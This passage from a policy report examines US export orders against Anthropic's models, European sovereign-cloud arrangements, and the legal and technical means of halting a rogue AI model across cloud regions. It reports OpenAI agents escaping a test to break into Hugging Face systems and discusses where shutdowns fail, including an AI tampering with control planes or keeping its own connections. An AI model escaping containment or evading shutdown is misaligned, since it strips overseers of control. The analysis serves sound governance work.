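The House version went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Congress had not enacted it when Commerce sent its letter, and on 25 June the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging lawmakers to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

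Even if the act became law, Commerce would still have to establish that a model was an item subject to export controls. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do this by publishing technical thresholds for models that worry the government, using a temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance whether a model might need a license, which Anthropic did not know about Fable 5.

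### What foreign governments did

The European Commission reacted within two days. It said the American measures should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Europeans had lost the models because of an order that, as written, let Americans keep using them, but Americans had lost them too. The complaint therefore applied more strongly after 26 June, when about 100 US organizations regained Mythos and foreign partners did not.

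Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened US allies' cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for British officials.

No foreign government is publicly known to have challenged the order in court or used a blocking statute against it. The dispute ended in less than three weeks, too soon for the EU to have extended its Blocking Regulation to American export controls. A government could have filed a discrimination complaint at the World Trade Organization, but such cases take years and the United States would have invoked national security.

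A host state also had little to requisition. Most foreign customers used the models over the internet, and many of the servers were probably in the United States. Sweden might have had a copy on its territory, but the Swedish government would have had to act on a Friday night, and it would have needed AWS's software to run the copy and Anthropic's classifiers to run it safely.

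## European measures to keep cloud services running after a foreign order

A host government that waits for a shutdown will usually act too late, so European governments and cloud companies are trying to arrange in advance for services to keep running after a U.S. order. Microsoft has promised European governments that it would fight such an order in court. Amazon has built a separate cloud in Germany, staffed by EU residents. In France, the European-owned companies S3NS and Bleu run Google's and Microsoft's software, respectively, in data centers they control.

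How well each arrangement would withstand a foreign order depends on who owns the service, who holds the administrator credentials (logins that let staff change or stop any server), where software updates come from, and how long the service could run if its American supplier cut it off.

| | Microsoft's public cloud in Europe | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS and Bleu |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | Microsoft, through an Irish company | Amazon, through German companies | Thales controls S3NS; Capgemini and Orange own Bleu |
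| **Administrator credentials** | Microsoft staff, with colleagues in Europe approving remote access | Amazon staff who live in the EU | Staff of the French companies |
| **Updates** | Microsoft | Amazon, with a copy of the source code in Europe | Google or Microsoft, after local checks |
| **If cut off** | Some customers could move to a partner's cloud | Indefinitely, according to Amazon | Services keep running but become less secure |

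### Microsoft's promise to go to court

On 30 April 2025, during a trade dispute between the United States and the EU, Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available". Its president, Brad Smith, said that officials in Washington were not talking about such an order but that European customers were worried (Chan, 2025, *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders*).

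Two Microsoft executives reported in April 2026 that the promise is now in the company's contracts with European national governments and the European Commission (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, *One year on*). A government could therefore sue Microsoft for complying with an order without contesting it. A private company with an ordinary contract may not have that right.

Microsoft's record suggests it would go to court. It sued the Obama administration four times and fought the Dublin email warrant for more than four years. But the company overstates its legal protection when it writes that Congress guaranteed its right to object to American demands for data that conflict with EU law. The CLOUD Act's special motion is not available for any EU country, and it applies only to disclosure orders.

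Microsoft has promised to contest a stop order but has not promised to disobey one. A lawsuit would not suspend the order by itself, so Microsoft would have to ask a judge to suspend it while the case continued. American judges grant such requests only if the company is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. They also consider the public interest, so the request would be harder to win if the government cited national security. A judge can rule within a day or two in an emergency, but under an is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received, Microsoft would have to halt the service before the hearing or risk penalties for each day it continued.

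Microsoft's promise is much more useful if the government gives notice. With 30 days to wind down a service, Microsoft could get a first court ruling and its customers could start copying their data.

### If Microsoft loses

Chan reported Smith as saying that Microsoft would "put in place business continuity arrangements" if it were losing. European companies would then take over some of the work. The main partner is Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP. Delos Cloud offers Microsoft's software to the German public sector from German data centers.

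Microsoft originally described these arrangements as a response to a court requiring it to suspend services. That left out sanctions and export controls, which take effect without a court. Microsoft closed this gap in a later overview, under which public bodies and highly regulated customers can move to a European-operated environment if a non-European government legally restricts Microsoft from serving them and Microsoft stops doing so.

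The wording still implies that the service would stop before the customer moved. A ministry with a second copy of its systems already at Delos might be running again within hours, but a ministry without one would have to get its data out of a cloud that Microsoft could no longer legally provide to it. Nayara complained of that problem in India. Capacity is another limit, since Microsoft has more than 200 data centers in Europe and Delos serves a much smaller group of customers.

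Microsoft also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use it. The code would help with repairs, but to run the cloud, the partners would also need engineers who understood the code, tools to turn it into working software, the digital keys that make Microsoft's servers accept an update, and control of the servers.

The order might also end the partners' permission to use Microsoft's code. The United States can claim authority over American software abroad, so an export order could forbid Microsoft to release the code to its partners. Partners who already had the code could ignore the order more easily, but they would risk American sanctions.

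### Microsoft's European board and remote access

Since 26 June 2025, a board made up entirely of European nationals has overseen Microsoft's European data centers. Microsoft says the board members work for Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, the Irish company that owns all its data center companies in Europe. They could object to an instruction from headquarters, and refuse one that broke European law. But Microsoft ultimately owns the Irish company and could replace them. And as long as engineers in Redmond can access the servers, they could carry out an order without consulting the board.

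Microsoft's Data Guardian system addresses part of this problem. Staff living in Europe must approve and monitor all remote access by Microsoft engineers to systems that store or process European customers' data, and a tamper-evident log records each access. If an American engineer sought access to shut down servers, a colleague in Dublin could in principle refuse, but would be disobeying an employer that was itself under a legal order. It is also unclear whether the approvals cover automatic commands from the control plane or a software update that disables a service.

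Customers who want more independence can run Microsoft's software on their own machines. Its Azure Local product can work without a connection to Microsoft, and a version of Microsoft's office software runs on Azure Local. An order to Microsoft would then not directly affect the running servers, but the customer would have to buy and maintain the hardware and would lose much of the convenience of a cloud.

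### Amazon's separate cloud in Germany

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first region in Brandenburg. It is much more separate from the rest of AWS than the Frankfurt region is, because it has its own partition, a group of regions with its own accounts and login system. Frankfurt shares a partition with most of the world's AWS regions, while AWS's Chinese regions and its regions for the US government have their own. A customer's ordinary AWS login does not work in the new cloud, and neither do the credentials of an engineer who runs the ordinary regions.

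Amazon has also given the sovereign cloud its own versions of services that ordinary regions can share, including billing and the systems that translate web addresses and certify that a connection is genuine. German companies run the cloud under managing directors who are EU citizens. Amazon says that only EU residents operate it and that the company is gradually moving to staffing it only with EU citizens.

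According to Amazon, the cloud does not critically depend on infrastructure outside the EU and could keep running indefinitely if it lost its connection to the rest of the world. In an emergency, its European staff would have access to a copy of the source code, so they could maintain the software without help from staff in Seattle.

The claim is plausible for the first weeks or months, because the staff, credentials and control plane are all in Europe, but it becomes less certain with time. AWS engineers around the world write and repair the code, but a much smaller European team would have to find and fix new security flaws alone. Disks and chips also fail, and AWS designs many of its server components in the United States and Israel. An American export order could stop replacements as well as updates.

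Amazon still owns the service, which is a bigger weakness. The US government could order the parent company in Seattle to have the German managing directors close the service, and Amazon could replace them if they refused. American sanctions can also bind a US company's foreign subsidiaries directly. The separate partition would then keep the service running only if the people in Brandenburg were willing to disobey Amazon.

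German law currently gives the managing directors little reason to refuse a shutdown ordered from abroad, since no general statute forbids one. If Germany passed such a statute, they would have a duty to refuse. A German court or minister could also put an administrator in charge, as French judges did at Fruehauf. The administrator would get working credentials and a copy of the code, as well as the machines and local staff. Taking over the ordinary Frankfurt servers would not provide the credentials or the code. A government takeover is therefore much more practical with this cloud, although Amazon did not build it for that purpose.

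Amazon's separation of its Brandenburg cloud from its Seattle headquarters prevents a stray command from Seattle from getting through. It would not delay a German manager who decided to comply with a foreign order, so the state would still have to act before the manager did.

### American software under French control

S3NS and Bleu offer American cloud software under French control. Thales, a French defense and technology group, controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software. Capgemini, an IT services company, and Orange, a telecoms company, formed Bleu to offer Microsoft's cloud and office software. The US government can give orders to Google and Microsoft, but those companies can't instruct the managers of S3NS and Bleu as an owner could.

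Both companies designed their services to meet SecNumCloud, a set of requirements from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. ANSSI qualified S3NS's service in December 2025. A qualification lasts three years, with an audit each year (EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026)). Along with many technical security rules, SecNumCloud limits foreign ownership and control:

- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main place of business in the EU.
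- No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together may not hold more than 39%.
- Foreign shareholders may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of the managers.
- Outside suppliers must leave the provider able to keep operating the service by itself.

These limits work against both orders to disclose data and orders to cut off service. An American court could require Google to hand over a French hospital's files, but Google would not have them in its possession, custody or control. If the US government ordered Google to cut off the hospital's cloud service, Google would not have the administrator credentials to do it.

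Google and Microsoft still write the software. Their French partners check the updates before installing them, so the partners' staff could catch a hidden shutdown command. They might still miss it, because an update to a large cloud can contain far more code than a small team can read.

If the updates stopped, the hospital's servers would keep running. If someone then discovered a serious flaw in the software, the French staff could isolate the affected systems or write a temporary fix, but some repairs would need Google's or Microsoft's engineers. The service would become easier to attack and less compatible with new equipment every month. Vincent Strubel, who heads ANSSI, has acknowledged that SecNumCloud does not end Europe's dependence on foreign technology and that losing updates would make systems less secure. He points out that purely European providers also use American components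 and software.

How long a service could safely continue would therefore depend partly on when a dangerous flaw appeared, which might be the next day or the next year. Even so, France would have time to negotiate, find other software or move its most important systems. It would be much better off than a customer of Microsoft's ordinary cloud after an immediate order.

SecNumCloud can keep Google from controlling the service, but the US government could still put pressure on the French owners. Thales, Capgemini and Orange all do business with American companies, and Thales has a stake in the American market. The threat of sanctions was enough to make a small Dutch provider drop the International Criminal Court as a customer.

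### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would write rules about ownership and control into EU law and aims to triple Europe's data center capacity within five to seven years. In the proposal, the Commission estimates that three non-EU hyperscalers control over 70% of the European cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. It lists unilateral foreign decisions that could disrupt services among the risks of this dependence. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said Europe must prevent outsiders from holding a "kill switch" over essential services, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026).

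The proposal defines four levels of assurance for cloud services:

- **Level 1.** The provider processes and stores data in the EU, as Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains. It can assess itself.
- **Level 2.** The provider must also show independence from foreign governments and disclose where its software comes from, according to Tech Times.
- **Level 3.** The service must be under European ownership and control, with further rules about staff. The Commission can let in providers from approved countries.
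- **Level 4.** This is the highest level, and the exception for approved countries does not extend to it. States are to use it for their most critical activities, including defense.

For levels 2 to 4, an independent auditor must examine the service and review it every year. A national authority then decides whether to recognize it, and authorities in other EU countries have 60 days to object. A service must also meet all the requirements of the lower levels. The law firm William Fry observes that what a provider can achieve depends less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home country (Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*). For example, technical separation doesn't change Amazon's ownership of its German cloud.

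The levels mainly bind public bodies that buy cloud services. Every public authority would need at least level 1 for services it buys for its own use. Each EU country would also have to identify the public activities that matter for public order, in areas such as health, energy, justice and defense, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. In choosing, the country would have to consider the risk of a service disruption, among other things. The Commission could overrule a choice it thought too weak.

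Authorities could depart from these rules if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. These exceptions could matter because few European services match everything the hyperscalers offer.

Private companies could still buy any cloud service they liked. Those in critical sectors such as banking and energy could choose to carry out similar assessments, and the Commission could later require assessments and protective measures in particular cases. The act would therefore not keep the Stuttgart machine maker online if the company used an ordinary American cloud.

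### Which foreign countries could qualify

Article 18 sets six conditions that a country must meet before its providers can qualify for level 3. The country must have adequate data protection, keep its market open to European cloud providers and give them equal access to government contracts. It must not have powers over the provider that conflict with the Data Act's limits on government access to data. It must not obstruct the supply of advanced technology. It also must not have any measure that could compel a provider to degrade or disrupt a service, or to comply with sanctions, unless the sanctions are legitimate under EU or national law.

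The United States would almost certainly fail the condition about disruption because of its sanctions and export control laws. Read literally, the condition would also exclude many friendly countries. Most governments can order a company to stop an activity in an emergency, and the exception for legitimate measures seems to cover only sanctions and similar restrictions. The Commission would probably have to interpret the condition loosely to approve any country.

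According to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), American companies can separate their EU subsidiaries completely, invest in sovereign services or give up the most sensitive contracts. They could also license software to companies like Bleu, which is probably the easiest way for Microsoft and Google to keep some of this business.

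Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, must both approve the act before it becomes law. The Council prepared a progress report for a telecoms ministers' meeting on 1 December 2026, and EconoTimes reports that it hopes for adoption in the last quarter of 2027. Countries would then have a year to complete their first risk assessments and up to another 12 months to move any service that fell short. Even on that schedule, some critical systems could remain on ordinary American clouds until about the end of 2029.

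### The American response

The US government was campaigning against such rules before the Commission published its proposal. On 18 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to oppose foreign limits on how US companies handle data, including requirements to keep it in a particular country. In his cable, which Reuters saw, he warned that these laws would raise costs, weaken cybersecurity and limit AI and cloud services (CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives*). He also asked diplomats to track new proposals and promote an international privacy forum that the United States helped found.

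After the order to Anthropic, the debate shifted from data to shutdowns. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the episode proved that the United States had a kill switch and was willing to use it. On 16 July, Rubio replied by sending diplomats talking points that included the line "There is no government 'magic button'", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. The talking points described the recent measures as pauses on narrow uses and a testing period for powerful new technology.

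No American official can switch off a European server directly, as Rubio correctly said, but customers would hardly notice the difference if companies obey orders within hours, as Anthropic did. The order also covered every foreign national in the world, so it was not narrow.

A third cable, dated 23 November, defended the CLOUD Act. Rubio objected to SecNumCloud, the proposed EU act and similar debates in Malaysia, and complained that governments were using fears about American access to data to justify rules that could disadvantage US companies. He wrote that the CLOUD Act "should not be conflated with China's data access rules", EconoTimes reports. Diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter with foreign officials and challenge policies that could shut American companies out of government contracts (International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback*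 (2026)).

Rubio's objection to the comparison with China is fair about search warrants, because American judges have to approve them. But it does not address the worry about stop orders, which often do not require a judge's approval. A promise not to use the laws behind stop orders against allies' public services would address the European concern more directly, though a later president could withdraw it.

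Associations representing companies from the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia have also objected to the act. They wrote to EU telecoms ministers the day before the ministers' 9 June meeting, stressing that their members had invested in Europe because its rules had historically been open (CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026)). A Council report has since described the proposal as keeping most of the market open to like-minded partners.

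### When the order is about a dangerous AI

Any measure that delays a coercive cut-off would also delay a shutdown ordered because an AI system had become dangerous. Suppose a stolen copy of a powerful model is attacking power grids from rented servers in several countries, including Germany, and the US government orders the cloud providers to halt it. A lawsuit, a refusal by European staff or a cloud that can run indefinitely without its parent company could each let the attack continue for longer. The people resisting the order might believe they were protecting German customers from American pressure.

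Microsoft's promise covers any government's order to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, with no exception for safety. An order to halt one customer's AI system might fall outside that wording. An order to shut down a whole region while investigators looked for an AI model would probably fall within it, and Microsoft might then have to contest the order even if it agreed with it.

The conflict arises only if the German authorities disagree with the Americans, do not know enough to decide or cannot act in time. If the German authorities also want the model stopped, a sovereign cloud could help, because its local staff can carry out a German order without waiting for headquarters. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But that procedure is meant for companies that sell models, not for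 a stolen copy that investigators have to find within hours.

A procedure agreed in advance could let governments treat orders to stop a dangerous system differently from orders to cut off other services. The United States and the EU could each appoint an office on duty day and night, with technical experts to assess evidence of the danger. An American request would have to name the model or account, describe the danger and explain how to recognize the machines involved. The European office would check the request and instruct local staff to act. A request to stop anything else, such as a hospital's records system or a ministry's email, would not qualify.

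The hardest decision would be what happens if the European office does not answer an American request to shut down a dangerous model. If the shutdown requires the office's consent, a slow or mistaken official could leave the model running. If the request takes effect automatically, the US government could shut down services in Europe on its own, as Europeans fear.

One compromise would be a short automatic pause. If the European office had not replied within, say, 30 minutes, local staff would suspend the named AI system for 24 hours without deleting anything. The system would then restart unless both sides agreed to keep it off, and neither side could request another pause on the same evidence. Halting a whole region would always require European consent. Losing one AI system for a day could still be costly, but threatening such a pause would give a government little leverage over an ally.

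The dispute over how dangerous the Fable 5 jailbreak was shows how hard it would be to agree on the evidence. European experts might well have refused to confirm an emergency, and the procedure would then have kept the model available in Europe, as intended, until the United States produced better evidence. That refusal would have been a serious mistake if the Americans had been right about the danger.

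Even with an agreement, the United States could also ignore the emergency procedure and send Microsoft an ordinary export order. Such an order would be easier to recognize as coercion, however, because the US government would have to explain why it had not used the procedure. A host state could then forbid compliance with foreign stop orders that did not come through the procedure. The EU would need a similar exception in Article 18, because a country that had agreed to safety shutdowns might otherwise fail the condition about disrupting services.

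The two sides are unlikely to agree on this soon, since even their talks on sharing electronic evidence, which should be easier, have been frozen since 2025. The United States and Britain would be a more promising pair to start with, because both have government institutes that test advanced models and both helped test Anthropic's safeguards. They could rehearse the procedure on a harmless model running in a London data center and measure how long it takes to find and pause every copy.

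## Could one order halt a hyperscaler's workloads in every region?

A hyperscaler's headquarters could probably stop most of the company's AI machines around the world within a few hours. But no American law clearly lets the government order this, and an AI system could keep running on hardware that American companies don't control. An order against a single customer would be much easier to justify and carry out.

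Suppose again that a stolen AI model is attacking power grids from rented servers in several countries. Investigators trace the attack to a company in Singapore that rents servers from all three of the largest American clouds. The US government could send the providers one of three orders:

- **Account order.** Suspend everything the Singapore company runs.
- **Model order.** Stop the stolen model wherever it is running, whoever the customer is.
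- **Accelerator order.** Halt every AI accelerator, the type of specialized chip that runs large AI models.

The government would probably begin with the account order. It might broaden the order if the attack continued, for example because copies of the model were running under names investigators did not know.

| Legal power | Account order | Model order | Accelerator order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | Strong if the customer is foreign | Weak | Doubtful abroad, very weak for American customers |
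| **Export controls** | Limited | Plausible for stolen weights | Weak for chips already installed |
| **Defense Production Act** | Poor fit | Doubtful | Broad wording, but untested |
| **Communications Act, section 706** | Poor fit | Poor fit | Only in war or under threat of war, and only in the US |
| **Court injunction** | Strong with good evidence | Possible if the order can identify the model | Very unlikely |

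### Sanctions and export controls

The Treasury could impose the account order by putting the Singapore company on its sanctions list, and the providers would have to stop serving it everywhere. The legal basis exists because presidents have kept a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in force since 2015. An American customer would be harder to list, because the emergency powers act covers property in which a foreigner has an interest.

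Sanctions suit the model order less well, because they apply to people and their property. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Part of the service ran on automatic programs that nobody could alter. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that these programs were not property, so the Treasury could not block them. Stolen model weights are easier to treat as property, but their owner is an American developer, so the government would have to rely on whatever property interest the thief or renter has in them.

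For the accelerator order, a president could cite the act's power to regulate the "use" of property in which a foreigner has an interest. That power might cover a server in Frankfurt that a German company rents, but it would not cover a server in Virginia that one American company rents from another. The act is therefore better suited to halting machines in Germany than in the United States. Courts would also be wary of such a broad reading, since the Supreme Court recently struck down most of the tariffs President Trump had imposed under the same act.

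Export controls would add little to the account order, because the Commerce Department has treated remote computing as a service, not an export. They are more useful against a stolen model. If the thief sent the weights abroad without a required license, the export regulations also forbid anyone who knows of the violation from storing or using the copy. Commerce could tell the providers about the theft and warn them that keeping the model running would break the law. It could also send them an is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received.

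However, a chip already in Frankfurt isn't exported again each time it performs a calculation. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that export controls govern who can acquire computing hardware, not how it is operated. Commerce could pressure a provider to switch off its current chips by threatening to withhold future ones, but that wouldn't give it the power to halt them.

### The Defense Production Act

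The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes two relevant powers. The government can make a company fill government orders before anyone else's, and the president can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but has rarely used it otherwise.

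Computing is a service and a data center is a facility, so the president could claim to be allocating accelerators away from every customer. Commerce's regulations support this claim by allowing directives that prohibit the use of selected services or facilities. The government could also place priority orders for all the available capacity and leave it idle.

A halt order fits the act poorly because Congress wrote the act to secure supplies, and shutting down chips doesn't supply anyone. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the act is meant to ensure that the country has the materials it needs for defense, and that Congress would have to explicitly authorize broad regulation of AI capabilities. The government could reply that the act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. A court might accept that argument during an attack on the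 power grid, but it would be less likely to accept it for a general halt that continued after the attack ended.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 to obtain its AI without restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein thought the government had a reasonable argument if it only wanted an existing product on different terms, and a weaker one if it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model. A shutdown fits neither description. He also observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior, and a threat against a cloud provider could work the same way.

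The allocation power does not clearly cover facilities abroad, so a provider could invoke the same presumption against extraterritoriality that helped Microsoft in the Dublin case. A deliberate violation can bring a $10,000 fine, which is small for a hyperscaler, or a year in prison, which executives would take seriously.

The Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2026. The administration was still relying on it in October, when it announced plans to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

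### The Communications Act and the courts

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, sometimes called an internet kill switch, lets the president close any "facility or station for wire communication" within US jurisdiction once he has proclaimed a war or the threat of one. Congress had telephone and telegraph companies in mind. The government could argue that the wording includes a data center's network connections, but accelerators do calculations rather than carry messages between people.

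Closing the network connections would also isolate the AI system without halting it. It could make a worldwide shutdown harder, because engineers in Seattle need those connections to send stop commands to Frankfurt. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues add in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that a government would have to reach many private companies to block every path into a data center, and a single missed path could be enough for the AI to stay connected. They consider the legal powers for this ill-suited, untested or both.

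They conclude that if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. A federal judge in Connecticut allowed something similar in April 2011, when she let the government take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and send those computers a command to stop the malicious program. The order covered only computers in the United States.

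A judge could approve the account order in much the same way, perhaps within a day and without first hearing from the Singapore company. The model order would need a reliable way to recognize the model, because a judge would hesitate to let providers shut down any customer they found suspicious.

The accelerator order would probably fail in court, because nearly all the customers it affected would have nothing to do with the attack. In 2010 a federal judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling imposed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. He objected that the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. Perez notes that the government then withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect, and that an appeals court held this did not violate the judge's order. An administration might therefore keep accelerators off for some time even after losing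 in court.

### Proposals for an emergency power

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system or service. None of those in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. The June 2026 executive order on AI did not create a general power to halt a model, and a voluntary accord that the White House and AI companies signed on 29 September does not mention halting one.

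Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed such a power in July in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering others an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the system's computing, cut off its users and shut it down.

The secretary of homeland security could order companies to halt workloads after a serious incident, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost it $20 million a day, a far more serious threat than a fine under the Defense Production Act.

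Even this bill would not clearly support any of the three orders to the cloud providers. The secretary could act only after an incident, and only against the company involved. The bill might not cover a provider that rents machines to the Singapore company, because the provider doesn't offer the stolen model to anyone. The bill lets officials investigate abroad where other laws permit, but it does not mention shutting down foreign data centers.

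In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters, as well as AI developers, to be able to carry out a shutdown, but the governor vetoed it. California and Congress produced further proposals for emergency shutdowns in November 2026, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. None has become law.

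South Korean law already grants a broader power. The head of any central government agency can require companies to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, unless the companies have good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this power would work in an emergency, because Korea has not made any particular institution responsible for using it.

### Finding the machines

Once the providers had a valid order, they would have to work out which machines to stop. This is easiest for the accelerator order, because a provider knows where all its accelerators are. For the account order, a provider can look up everything the Singapore company rents, though the company may have opened other accounts under false names.

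The model order is the hardest to carry out. A provider can quickly remove a model from its own catalog, as AWS did with Fable 5, but customers can also load a model onto rented servers themselves, and the provider does not normally inspect their files. It could search for an exact copy of the stolen weights, but a simple file comparison would fail if even one number had been changed.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud providers could realistically detect. It proposes that governments use these companies as regulatory intermediaries, much as governments require banks to check customers and block illegal payments. Providers would help secure AI systems against theft, keep records of large users, verify what those users were doing and enforce the rules. Enforcement could include disabling an AI system that had become uncontrollable.

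Researchers have found that providers already have enough technical and billing data to estimate how much computing a customer uses. With some development, providers could probably also tell whether a large workload is training a model or running one. Learning more, such as what data a customer used for training, would require access to the customer's code and data.

With this information, a provider could shortlist customers with enough accelerators to run the stolen model, then check which of their servers were sending traffic to the power companies under attack. Suspending everyone on the shortlist would probably stop many innocent businesses, but inspecting their files first would take time and might break privacy law in Europe.

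A provider also can't stop an AI system before someone notices the problem. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to Perez, OpenAI needed another four days to trace the attack to its own agents. OpenAI has since said it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Such procedures could work faster than any government order, but only on machines that OpenAI controls.

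### How a command would spread

A customer's AWS account works in all the provider's ordinary commercial regions. AWS manages permission changes in Northern Virginia and copies them to the other regions, which can then check logins by themselves. AWS could therefore lock the Singapore company out of all these regions with one change.

Locking the company out would not stop the attack, however, because its servers would keep running until AWS stopped them through each region's control plane. A short program could do this in every region at once. AWS normally introduces changes in stages so that a mistake in one region doesn't take down the others, but in an emergency it would have to skip that precaution.

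The command would not automatically reach AWS's separate partitions. AWS could send another command to its US government regions. But it would need its European staff to stop workloads in the sovereign cloud, and the Chinese companies that run its mainland China regions to stop workloads there.

Three large outages in 2025 give some idea of how quickly one change can spread and what it leaves running.

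#### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's incident report traces this outage to the system that checks whether customers are allowed to make a request. An automated change added a policy with blank fields to the system's database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The blank fields crashed the checking software in region after region, and customers could no longer use many Google services. Servers that customers had already started were not affected.

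Google's repair is better evidence about a deliberate shutdown than the failure itself. Engineers had a switch ready to turn off the faulty check about 25 minutes after the outage began. They had applied it worldwide within 40 minutes of the start, so the rollout took about 15 minutes. Some services took much longer to recover, partly because so many copies of the checking software restarted at once in Google's largest region that they overloaded its database.

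#### AWS, 19 and 20 October 2025

AWS's outage began when two automated processes interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database service in Northern Virginia. Other AWS services there depended on the database, including the one that starts new servers. AWS reported that servers already running stayed healthy, though some customers had trouble connecting to them.

The outage mostly stayed in one region, as AWS intended when it separated its regions. But for about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, could not log in in any region, because Redshift looked up their permissions in Northern Virginia.

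AWS restored the database in less than three hours, but customers could not start new servers normally for roughly another 11 hours. The system that assigns physical machines had fallen so far behind that it could not catch up without help. If AWS had stopped every accelerator by mistake, restarting them could easily have taken longer than stopping them.

#### Microsoft Azure, 29 October 2025

The Azure outage affected Front door, a global network that directs users to websites and apps. According to Microsoft's review, ordinary changes by customers produced faulty settings that caused crashes only after a delay, so they passed the automatic safety checks. The settings spread worldwide and disrupted services, including Microsoft's own office software and the website where customers manage their servers, for more than eight hours. The servers behind Front Door could keep working, and Microsoft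 suggested that customers send traffic to them by another route.

#### What the outages say about a shutdown

Single changes have disrupted Google and Microsoft services around the world. But in all three outages, the failures mainly affected the systems that let people reach or manage servers, and servers that were already running stayed up. An order that caused the same kind of failure would keep ordinary users from reaching an AI model on those servers, but it might do little to stop an AI agent that was already running and could make its own connections to the outside world.

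The outages show a practical risk in relying on remote shutdown. Engineers normally send stop commands through the control plane, so if it has already failed, or the AI system has tampered with it, they may need someone in the data center to switch the machines off. The outages don't show that a provider would be unable to shut down active servers, because nobody was trying to.

Cutting the electricity supply may not work quickly either. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent cases in which data centers lost grid power but kept running on backup power. An operator can also switch off its backup generators, but a power company usually can't.

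### How much computing American companies could reach

Richardson and colleagues estimated how much of the world's computing power the United States could claim authority over. They took a figure of 54% for the share located on US soil, from the market research company Synergy Research Group. They then looked at 775 data center projects in other countries and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. If that share also holds for computing power, the total is:

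0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

About 76% of the world's computing power would be in the United States or run by American companies elsewhere. Among foreign projects that reportedly involve AI, American companies operate 56% by investment value, which raises the total to about 80%.

These figures are rough, partly because they measure different things. Synergy's 54% is a share of computing capacity, while the 48% is a share of the money for existing and planned projects of many kinds. A dollar doesn't buy the same amount of computing everywhere, and some planned projects will never open. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction. They also warn that they probably missed a lot of Chinese investment.

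The biggest gap in the data is the 36% of foreign investment for which no operator could be identified. The 76% estimate in effect assumes that none of these data centers has an American operator. If all of them did, the total would rise to about 93%. If the American share were about three-quarters, as it is for projects with known operators, the total would be about 89%. Counting any missing Chinese projects would lower all these figures.

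Even an accurate total would overstate what a single order could stop, because the total covers every American operator and every data center on US soil. An order to AWS alone would reach much less. The researchers' list of American operators also includes Equinix, which mainly rents space, power and network connections to companies that bring their own servers. Equinix could cut off a customer's electricity but normally couldn't log in to the machines and stop a particular model.

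### When Germany objects

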